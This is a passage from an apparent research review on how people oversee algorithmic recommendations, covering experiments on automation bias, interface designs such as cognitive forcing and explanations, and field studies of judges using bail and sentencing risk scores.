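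Even so, Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the generic model and the fair one at the same rate, 55 per cent, barely more than the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation, and those with advice earned no more than those without it. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is known to be more accurate.

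Although the advice was weak, it changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals working without it favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair model, the advantage for women disappeared but Germans kept theirs. With the generic model, women were at a disadvantage. Such a small effect is hard to see in one person's twelve choices, but it adds up over thousands of choices.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair model to favour applicants they preferred, but in their own analysis, participants' stated preferences had the same influence on their choices with a fair model, a generic model or no model. People with advice acted on their own prejudices no more than usual, but they did not filter out the prejudice in the advice, so both affected the result.

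The EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first point well, but the pay scheme may have made the reviewers look more indifferent than they were. They earned money only through the applicant's performance, so refusing to discriminate could lose them money and never earned them any. The generic models were also more accurate in the researchers' tests, at about 91 to 92 per cent compared with 84.5 per cent. A real employer may create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

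People followed biased advice far more often in an American hiring experiment. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. Norton (2026), a news report on such research, gives the rate of compliance in its title, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

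Differences in what participants could see probably explain part of the gap between 55 and 90 per cent. When candidates were equally qualified, participants had no reason in any single file to reject the advice, and the bias became visible only across several choices. In the European experiment, applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, so participants often had reasons to disagree. A reviewer who sees one file at a time may therefore approve each recommendation for a defensible reason and still let a discriminatory pattern through.

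### Cadets and civilians

Training might make people better at using advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Everyone in the public group was 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After answering, most received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told some that the recommendation came from an AI and others that it came from a human analyst. The following results are for AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide.

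| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, counting only trials with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to follow right advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first row understates how often wrong advice misled people in both groups, because it also counts trials in which the advice was right and could not have misled anyone. The second row is a better estimate. In both rows, the cadets' figure is about half the other group's.

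Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as algorithm aversion and conclude that people reject right advice much more often than they accept wrong advice. The numbers may not support this. The researchers counted 516 trials for the cadets, which is close to the expected total number of easy trials with AI advice (236 cadets × five easy rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). So the count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer when the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected right advice. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

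Rejecting correct advice can be dangerous. Their example is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

The cadets' resistance to wrong advice may come from their training, which includes lessons on AI, but the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, close to chance. The difference in resistance remained after the researchers adjusted for this and for knowledge of AI. They could not adjust for the date, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the task requires no knowledge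 of technology. However, using chatbots that make mistakes could have taught anyone in that time to be wary of machine advice.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. The researchers found no significant difference between an AI adviser and a human analyst, and neither did Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to an adviser, in which case replacing the machine with a human expert would not remove it.

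### What short experiments leave out

The cadets needed about twelve minutes for the survey, and the recruiters and bankers made twelve choices each, whereas a benefits officer may review the same system's output for years. Her skill may decay, as Bainbridge feared, and she may stop opening files. She could also learn when to trust the system, as the freestyle chess amateurs did with their engines, but only if somebody tells her which decisions turned out to be wrong. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study said they lacked this kind of feedback.

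Researchers also need enough errors to measure, so they make the experimental machine wrong in 30 per cent of cases or more, while an officer's system may be wrong in 5 per cent. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Laboratory results may therefore understate how often an officer would follow a system's rare mistakes.

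The stakes were also small. Cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course grade, the recruiters earned about €6, and no one's home depended on their answers. Real consequences might make an officer more careful, but they might also make her afraid to override the machine's advice. Experimenters can impose a time limit, but they have not reproduced the pressure from a manager who expects ninety files by the end of the day and asks for a written explanation of every override.

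These experiments may understate how useful reviewers are. The Joint Research Centre gave its professionals and its models the same facts about each applicant to keep the comparison fair. Vaccaro and colleagues left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone, and many of the experiments they pooled measured only overall accuracy. An officer can telephone a claimant, whereas the radiologists, the online workers and the cadets had to decide from what was on the screen.

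## Experiments on the design of the interface

How often an officer overrides a machine's correct and incorrect outputs depends partly on the interface. It may show the machine's answer before or after she has formed her own, and it may make disagreeing harder than agreeing. Researchers have varied such features to find out which ones help people catch errors. Many of the basic experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and used simulated AI or small models, so they are better evidence about people than about today's systems.

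### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to stop and think before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used the idea first. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives three examples: checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a requirement to propose another hypothesis before accepting a diagnosis.

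*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. In one forcing design, participants answered first and could change their answer after seeing the advice. In another they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they clicked a button to see it. The study compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and with no AI.

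| Participants who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no advice. It also did not significantly change accuracy across all meals. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the totals imply that when it was right, people were correct about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and 67 per cent with forcing. Forcing apparently made them reject some good advice as well.

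That is a problem for an office whose system makes few mistakes. If the same rates applied to a machine that is right 95 per cent of the time, accuracy would be about 69 per cent with immediate advice and 65 per cent with forcing. These figures follow the same logic as the review condition. They are only a rough guide, because people would probably treat a more accurate system differently. Forcing is easier to justify where a missed error does much more harm than a mistaken override.

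The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people decided better if they saw the advice after making their own decision, but their experiment did not show that this order works better than a 30-second wait. For an officer with ninety files a day, the wait alone would take 45 minutes.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. Differences in trust and preference were small enough to be due to chance, but people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An agency that chooses the screen its staff like best may therefore choose one that leads them to miss more errors. When participants had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right, forcing significantly improved performance when the advice was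 wrong only among those who said they enjoyed mental effort.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulation by chatbots, reports that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in an experiment on psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants. The failure was clearest among people who disliked mental effort. The study also reports no known test of forcing as a defence against manipulation in a long conversation with a chatbot. An agency that lets officers question a language model therefore cannot assume that results from single decisions apply to such conversations.

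### When an explanation is worth checking

Buçinca and colleagues cite research on choosing medical treatments in which explanations did not help people detect wrong recommendations. Designers often hope that an explanation will let people spot faulty reasoning, but Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely examine each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent.

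Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe this as a choice based on costs and benefits. A reviewer can accept the output, check the explanation or do the task herself. Let *r* be the cost of doing the task, *v* the cost of checking the explanation, *p* the chance that the output is wrong, and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong one. If we assume for simplicity that both checking and redoing reveal every error, an explanation makes her catch errors she would otherwise have accepted when

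v < pL < r

Suppose it takes an officer twelve minutes to calculate a claimant's income and one minute to check the system's explanation of its own calculation. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and she thinks avoiding an error is worth an hour of her time, looking for one is worth three minutes. She will check the explanation but not redo the calculation. If checking also took twelve minutes, she would do neither, and the explanation would make no difference. If only 1 per cent of outputs were wrong, looking for an error would be worth 36 seconds, so she would not check even when it took only a minute.

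Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce people's reliance on wrong AI answers. Participants had to find which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. The mazes ranged from 10 by 10 squares to 50 by 50. Some participants saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which they could check by looking for a place where it crossed a wall. Others got a written list of turns, which they had to trace through the maze. According to *AI Watchdog*, the five studies, with 731 participants, found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than solving the maze.

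In these mazes, whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so the explanation always exposed the mistake. Many real explanations don't expose mistakes this way. If the benefits system lists "recent pay" as a strong influence on a refusal, an officer can't tell from that whether the income is right, but she can see the mistake immediately if it shows December's pay multiplied by twelve.

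An explanation that is no easier to check than the task can make people accept more errors. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Each version of each task had about 100 participants. Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation, which either highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short written argument for the AI's answer to a logic question.

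Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. With the beer reviews, for example, people were right 89 per cent of the time with the confidence score alone and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. In the beer and logic tasks, explaining the AI's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. Highlighted words are a poor check because the reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether the opinion changes at the end, and reading it takes only about 17 seconds anyway.

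Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with its uncertain recommendations, but it did not significantly improve accuracy. Replacing the AI's highlighted passages with ones chosen by a person did not significantly improve accuracy either.

Of these tasks, the logic questions most resemble advice from a language model, which can argue fluently for a wrong answer. People wrote the arguments in that experiment, so better prose would not solve the problem. A more promising approach is to divide the model's work into parts that a person can inspect. In a data analysis study cited in *AI Watchdog*, people verified and steered the output better when they could see and edit the AI's subgoals and assumptions. If a model has read a claimant's letter, an officer could check an assumption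 such as "December overtime is regular pay" against one payslip. *AI Watchdog* also reports that showing only part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with giving no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better.

### Explanations of bias

Some explanations describe how fair a system is. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans without expertise to grant or deny parole. The candidates' profiles came from COMPAS data, which the researchers altered so that Black and white candidates, and men and women, had the same criminal histories and rates of reoffending.

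Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with both recommendations and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was and how much each fact about the candidate contributed to the bias. Both the recommendations and the charts were simulated. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the figures in the charts came from a random number generator.

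| | Alone | With AI | With AI and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates, in points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone, in points | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude from the shrinking gap that the charts made decisions fairer. But participants made more decisions in the later columns, which would by itself shrink the gap. Someone who decides eight cases alone sees four Black and four white candidates, so one more mistake about either group changes the gap by 25 points. With 32 cases, one more mistake changes it by about six. The fourth row gives the average gap for an unbiased participant who is right 60 per cent of the time about both groups. The gaps in the experiment are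 no larger than these.

Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation before the study and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. That is hard to reconcile with this calculation, and repeating the experiment with equal numbers would settle the question. They also report that the share of parole denials that were correct rose from 45 per cent without AI to 63 per cent with the charts. But a participant deciding eight cases may have denied parole only two or three times, so small numbers could distort this figure too.

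It is clearer that the charts made the system significantly harder to use. Even after watching an introductory video, participants correctly identified the group harmed by the bias only 60 per cent of the time. Such a chart would also give a benefits officer little help with an individual claim. She might learn from it that the system is biased against immigrants in general, but she would still have to find out whether the system had miscalculated the claimant's income.

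### Confidence scores

In the beer experiment, people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people alone and 84 per cent for the AI. Human-AI combinations usually fail to achieve such synergy, but the conditions here were favourable. The AI and the participants were about equally accurate, participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and a bonus rewarded accuracy above 90 per cent, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

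Bansal and colleagues did not test the recommendation without the score, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the score. In the meal experiment, one of the two ordinary designs displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure. People did not do significantly better with that design than with the other, which never displayed confidence. The case for showing confidence therefore depends partly on whether the score helps predict which outputs are wrong.

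Bansal and colleagues used 50 reviews for each of their review tasks, and the AI made eight mistakes in each set. Seven of the eight were among the 25 reviews where it was least confident, so a person with limited time could have concentrated on those and still had a chance to catch nearly all the mistakes.

The AI's original scores were badly calibrated, which Bansal and colleagues say is common in neural networks. They corrected the scores before showing them to participants, so the experiment did not test how people would respond to the original ones. Suppose a system instead displays an uncorrected score of "95 per cent" beside 1,000 refusals, of which only 700 are right. An officer who believes the score expects 50 errors when there are 300. If she weighs the effort of each check against its chance of finding an error, she will check too little, because she thinks that chance is a sixth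 of what it really is.

An agency can correct this if it knows which past decisions were right. It would collect the cases in which the system displayed about 95 per cent and, if 70 per cent of those decisions were right, display 70 per cent in similar cases from then on. This makes the number accurate on average but no better at distinguishing right decisions from wrong ones. If the system had displayed 95 per cent for every claimant, the officer would see 70 per cent for every claimant and still would not know which files to open.

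### The effort of disagreeing

At level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, disagreeing usually takes more work than agreeing. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how much such extra work matters. They gave 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports. A figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI" appeared under each table's heading, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves but modelled the mistakes on ones that language models had made in the same task.

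Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The second group corrected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones. It also made fewer false corrections, so its accuracy was no lower, at 68 per cent compared with 66 per cent for the first group. That difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

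The extra work may have reduced false corrections because someone who searches the table for the right figure sometimes finds that the AI had already given it. In a benefits office, though, accuracy could stay the same while wrongful refusals rise. Beck and colleagues recommend that agencies worried about this have one person judge whether each output is right and another correct those marked wrong, so that disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing.

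Other features that managers might rely on had little effect. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve results, although it was only £0.75. Results were also no different whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong. Participants who had expressed negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate than those with positive views, because they missed fewer mistakes. But the AI was wrong on four of the seven figures used to measure accuracy. Sceptics also made more false corrections, and if the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, these could outnumber the extra errors they caught.

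The kind of mistake mattered far more than the design of the screen. Participants caught 82 per cent of the errors with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that required them to understand the rules on what to count. By analogy, an officer might easily notice that the system has entered $4,300 instead of $3,400 but miss that it should not have treated overtime as regular pay. If she does not know the rule on overtime, making it easier to disagree with the system will not help her catch that error.

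### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

Agencies sometimes ask officers to justify an override but not an approval. None of these experiments compared this with asking for reasons in both cases. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites earlier work as showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they must consider why it might be wrong. This appears to refer to the meal experiment, but participants there only had to decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or click to see it, and none had to give a reason.

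Beck and colleagues hypothesized that people avoid whichever answer brings more work, such as writing a justification. Their experiment gives only indirect evidence about justifications, but if requiring a figure discouraged corrections, requiring a justification would probably discourage overrides. They leave open whether loan officers, for example, would reject fewer AI recommendations if each rejection needed extra documentation.

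Requiring reasons for both approvals and disagreements would remove the difference in effort, but officers could soon start pasting "I agree with the calculation" into every approval. The screen could include a required field for which months' pay the officer used, whether she agrees or disagrees. This would be harder to fill in without opening the file, and a supervisor could compare the answer with the payslips. Whether it would improve decisions is unknown.

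### A case screen for a benefits officer

Suppose the warehouse worker earned $2,100 a month from July to November and $3,400 in December, and the income limit is $30,000 a year. The system multiplies December's pay by twelve, gets $40,800 and recommends refusal.

The officer's screen first shows the six monthly payments and the limit, without the recommendation. She chooses "under", "over" or "cannot tell". The payments add up to $13,900, so she estimates a yearly income of about $27,800 and chooses "under". The screen then shows "$3,400 × 12 = $40,800", the recommendation to refuse, and how often similar outputs have been right. She can see that the system has treated one unusual month as typical. She clicks "disagree" and selects the months she used, and a colleague recalculates the income.

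The times in this table are illustrative, and an agency would have to replace them with its own measurements.

| Feature | Evidence | Extra time per file |
|---|---|---|
| Officer answers before seeing the recommendation | Buçinca and colleagues found more right answers when the AI was wrong, but no overall gain; a later experiment on psychiatric decisions found no benefit from forcing | 60 seconds |
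| System shows its calculation beside the payments | Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations help when they are easier to check than the task | 20 seconds |
| System shows a corrected confidence score | Bansal and colleagues found synergy with such a score, but did not test advice without it | 5 seconds |
| "Agree" and "disagree" each take one click | Beck and colleagues found fewer corrections when correcting took extra work | None for the officer; 12 minutes for a colleague when she disagrees |
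| Officer selects the months she used, whichever answer she gives | No direct test; inferred from the effect of extra work | 30 seconds |

If the agency uses the first step only for proposed refusals, an officer who sees it will know what the system has recommended, so the agency has to include some proposed grants as well. If 40 of the officer's 90 files go through the full screen, this adds about 77 minutes of work. At her present pace of five minutes per file, she would clear about 77 files a day instead of 90, before counting her colleague's time. If her manager still expects 90, she will probably save time by choosing "cannot tell" and waiting for the recommendation.

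The screen also depends on having the right records. If the employer had reported only December's pay, the officer would see a single payment of $3,400 and could make the same mistake as the system. She would then need the claimant's telephone number and enough time to call.

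## Measurements in courts, clinics and software work

American bail courts offer the best evidence on how real decision-makers use a machine's advice. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home to await trial, and many judges see a risk score first. Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random. In other places, researchers have shown judges the score in a random half of cases to separate its effect from other differences between cases.

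### Missing outcomes and mixed motives

If a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss a court date, nobody can observe what the other 30 would have done. A researcher who assumes that they would have behaved like released defendants of the same age with the same criminal record may be wrong. The judge may have jailed one of them for saying in court that he was leaving the state, and the data do not include that remark. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

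Judges also weigh more than risk. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges may care about violent crime in particular, or about racial inequity. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk scores, that judges also consider just punishment and deterrence in sentencing. A judge who releases a mother with a high score may have judged her risk correctly and decided that her children need her. In that case, it would be wrong to count the release as a failed prediction.

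Even the recorded outcomes are imperfect. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and how many do depends partly on local police resources. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore trust studies of missed court dates more, because courts record those themselves.

### Judges compared with an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to deal with the missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. If the court assigns cases at random, the two judges see similar defendants. A researcher can take the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose behaviour is on record, and have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest to jail. With the ten the lenient judge had already jailed, that makes 20, the same number the strict judge jailed, so the researcher can compare how the 80 people released in each case behaved. This does not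 work for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail, so Kleinberg and colleagues simulated their outcomes under several assumptions.

In separate simulations, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, and reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Kleinberg and colleagues report that it could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that "crime" here primarily meant failing to appear in court.

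The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 per cent. Strict judges jailed additional people from every level of risk, not just from the high-risk group. The current charge seems to have misled the judges, who tended to release high-risk defendants accused of something minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous if the charge was serious.

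The researchers trained a second model only to imitate the judges' decisions, and it also did better than the judges. Its training did not include information about who went on to offend, so its advantage probably came from applying the judges' habits more consistently.

No judge in the study saw the algorithm's output, so these figures describe an algorithm that replaces judges. They are also simulated, and depend partly on what the researchers assume about judges' aims. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe Rambachan's later analysis of the same data, which used weaker assumptions. He estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, and found that an algorithm would improve on their decisions where they made these mistakes. Whether it should take over every decision depended on how one weighs jailing against crime.

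Kleinberg and colleagues also built a more sophisticated algorithm than most courts use. Most scores in use come from simple statistical formulas, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real application of advanced machine learning to crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### Showing the score in half the cases

The Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of American jurisdictions give to judges, is one of the simple formulas. It uses a defendant's age and criminal history to produce one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violence. Each jurisdiction then uses its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation.

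*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of the assessment, in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. The judge received the system's output only in even-numbered cases, as a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge could require cash bail, which the defendant had to deposit to be released, or accept a signed promise to return.

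In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) examine a related trial in four Utah counties. Judges there made this first decision from files, without a hearing, so neither the defendant nor a lawyer could tell them anything. The researchers obtained the same files the judges had seen.

The table gives results for 1,891 cases from Wisconsin and 9,855 from Utah. Some of the percentages were calculated from the published counts and shares.

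| | Wisconsin, score not shown | Wisconsin, score shown | Utah, score not shown | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Judge required cash bail when the recommendation was release without it | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Judge did not require cash bail when the recommendation was against release without it | 57% | 48% | 15% | 16% |

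In the Wisconsin trial, judges agreed with the recommendations 70 per cent of the time without seeing them. Showing them the recommendations raised agreement by about six percentage points, and the rise was about the same in Utah. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report the 70 per cent as the rate at which judges who saw the recommendations followed them. An agency could make the same mistake on a much larger scale if it took its officers' rate of agreement as a measure of the system's influence.

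Judges in the Wisconsin trial were also more lenient than the assessment recommended, while those in the Utah trial were much harsher. When the assessment recommended releasing someone without cash bail, Utah judges who saw the recommendation still required cash bail 72 per cent of the time.

### Why the errors did not fall

Random assignment lets researchers compare errors even though they cannot see every outcome. Each half of the Wisconsin cases should contain about the same share of people who would miss court if released on a promise. In the data Imai and colleagues analysed, judges released 705 people on a promise in each half. Of these, 218 missed court in the group without the score and 221 in the group with it. If the score had helped judges identify unreliable defendants, fewer people should have missed court in the group with the score, and more of the reliable defendants would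 have avoided bail.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed updated interim data from the trial. They found no significant change in errors about missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Since judges who saw the score agreed with it more often, the changes it prompted probably did about as much harm as good. The full data might still reveal a small effect. Imai and colleagues had also found tentative signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, which a comparison of averages would partly hide.

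Ben-Michael and colleagues then asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the recommendations. They could calculate only a range, because nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved without it. Even so, following the recommendations would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed, especially for non-white defendants.

This may not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, whose algorithm did better than judges, because they compared the two at the same rate of jailing. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the system recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases and the judges required it in 25 per cent. Anyone who requires bail more often will usually require it unnecessarily more often, even if they rank defendants by risk equally well. The result may therefore reflect where local officials set the threshold for bail as much as the quality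 of the scores. It also depends on how one values the two kinds of error. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues could conclude that the judges were preferable only if one unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.63 times as much as one missed date.

They also searched for the best rule for when to show judges the score. The rule they found would show it only for defendants with fairly high risk scores and a warning about violence, and would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point. They gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and it too would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did. That model is now old, so the result is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

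In Utah, showing judges the score made them more lenient, so the more harm one attributes to cash bail, the stronger the case that the score improved their decisions.

Imai and colleagues use the Utah data to point out a deeper limitation of risk scores. A score estimates what will happen if a judge releases someone without bail, but not what bail would change. Some defendants would stay out of trouble and some would offend again whether or not bail was required. Bail would stop others from offending, and could even cause some to offend, for example if a man lost his job because he could not pay. Two defendants with the same score may belong to different groups, so a judge could not tell from even a perfectly accurate score which of them to require bail from.

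### Judges who gain by overriding

A few people's overrides can be useful even when overrides don't help on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such people in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to introduce a risk score for bail.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants and the algorithm recommends releasing 70. If she is only more lenient and adds the ten defendants with the next lowest scores, she releases the same 80 people the algorithm would have chosen at her rate. But if she picks different people, their behaviour shows whether she predicts misconduct better or worse than the algorithm. To estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, they extrapolated from judges who released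 more people. This was possible because the court assigned cases almost at random.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised pretrial misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than a coin flip. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges as 62, so this group is only about six judges.

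The successful judges would be hard to identify from their files. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for apparently similar defendants. They were no more experienced, and their only notable difference in background was that fewer had worked in law enforcement. A court that limited all its judges to the same number of overrides would therefore restrict the successful ones as much as the rest.

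The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the same information the first one had. The successful judges did better than these predicted decisions, so they were probably adding something useful. The other judges did worse than the predictions, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise. For example, they gave too much weight to an address in another state, which predicts little. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

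In a survey, the successful judges said they paid more attention to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova and colleagues suggest that teaching judges what to look for could improve their overrides, but they have not tested this.

Part of the difference may come from the conditions judges set rather than from better prediction. The successful judges more often required addiction treatment or counselling and less often required money. If treatment keeps defendants out of trouble, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct even if she is no better at estimating risk. She may still be making better decisions, but an algorithm that could recommend treatment might achieve some of the same gain.

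In terms of the review condition, most of these judges spoiled more decisions than they corrected. But they all had access to the algorithm's advice, so the results do not show how well they would have done without it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2003 Virginia introduced a score to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. A 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges there also often departed from the recommendations. An offender's age, marital status and employment predicted departures, mostly towards leniency, while Black offenders tended to receive longer sentences than the score implied. The recommendations lost influence over time.

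Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following every recommendation would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have behaved like released people with the same score. If the judges imprisoned some of them for good reasons that the score did not capture, the increase in reoffending would be larger than estimated.

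The score's falling influence matters because the laboratory experiments were too short to show whether people rely on a system more or less as they get used to it. Judges in Virginia came to rely on it less. They may have discovered the score's weaknesses or returned to their old habits, and the decline alone doesn't show which. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges rely too heavily on risk scores, and that this should reduce fears of automation bias.

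That conclusion is reasonable when applied to how often judges follow advice, but less secure when applied to how well they choose which advice to follow. A judge who rejects 40 per cent of recommendations may still accept most of the wrong ones. The radiologists in the mammography experiment disagreed with about a fifth of the correct suggestions and were still misled by many of the incorrect ones.

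### Why a benefits officer may behave differently

Judges are unusually free to disagree with an automated score. A benefits officer's manager can ask her to explain an override or set a target that leaves no time for overrides, while judicial independence normally protects judges from both. Judges also have higher status and are used to receiving advice they can reject. They often have information that isn't reflected in the score, whereas the officer may have only the records the system has already processed.

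Lack of time is probably not the whole explanation. The Utah judges held no hearing and decided from the charges, a short police statement and any criminal records they chose to look up, yet they rejected most recommendations for release without bail. But judges do follow some advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors in setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation.

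Elections can also limit judges' independence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied judges who face competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and misconduct rates hardly changed, so the extra compliance seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

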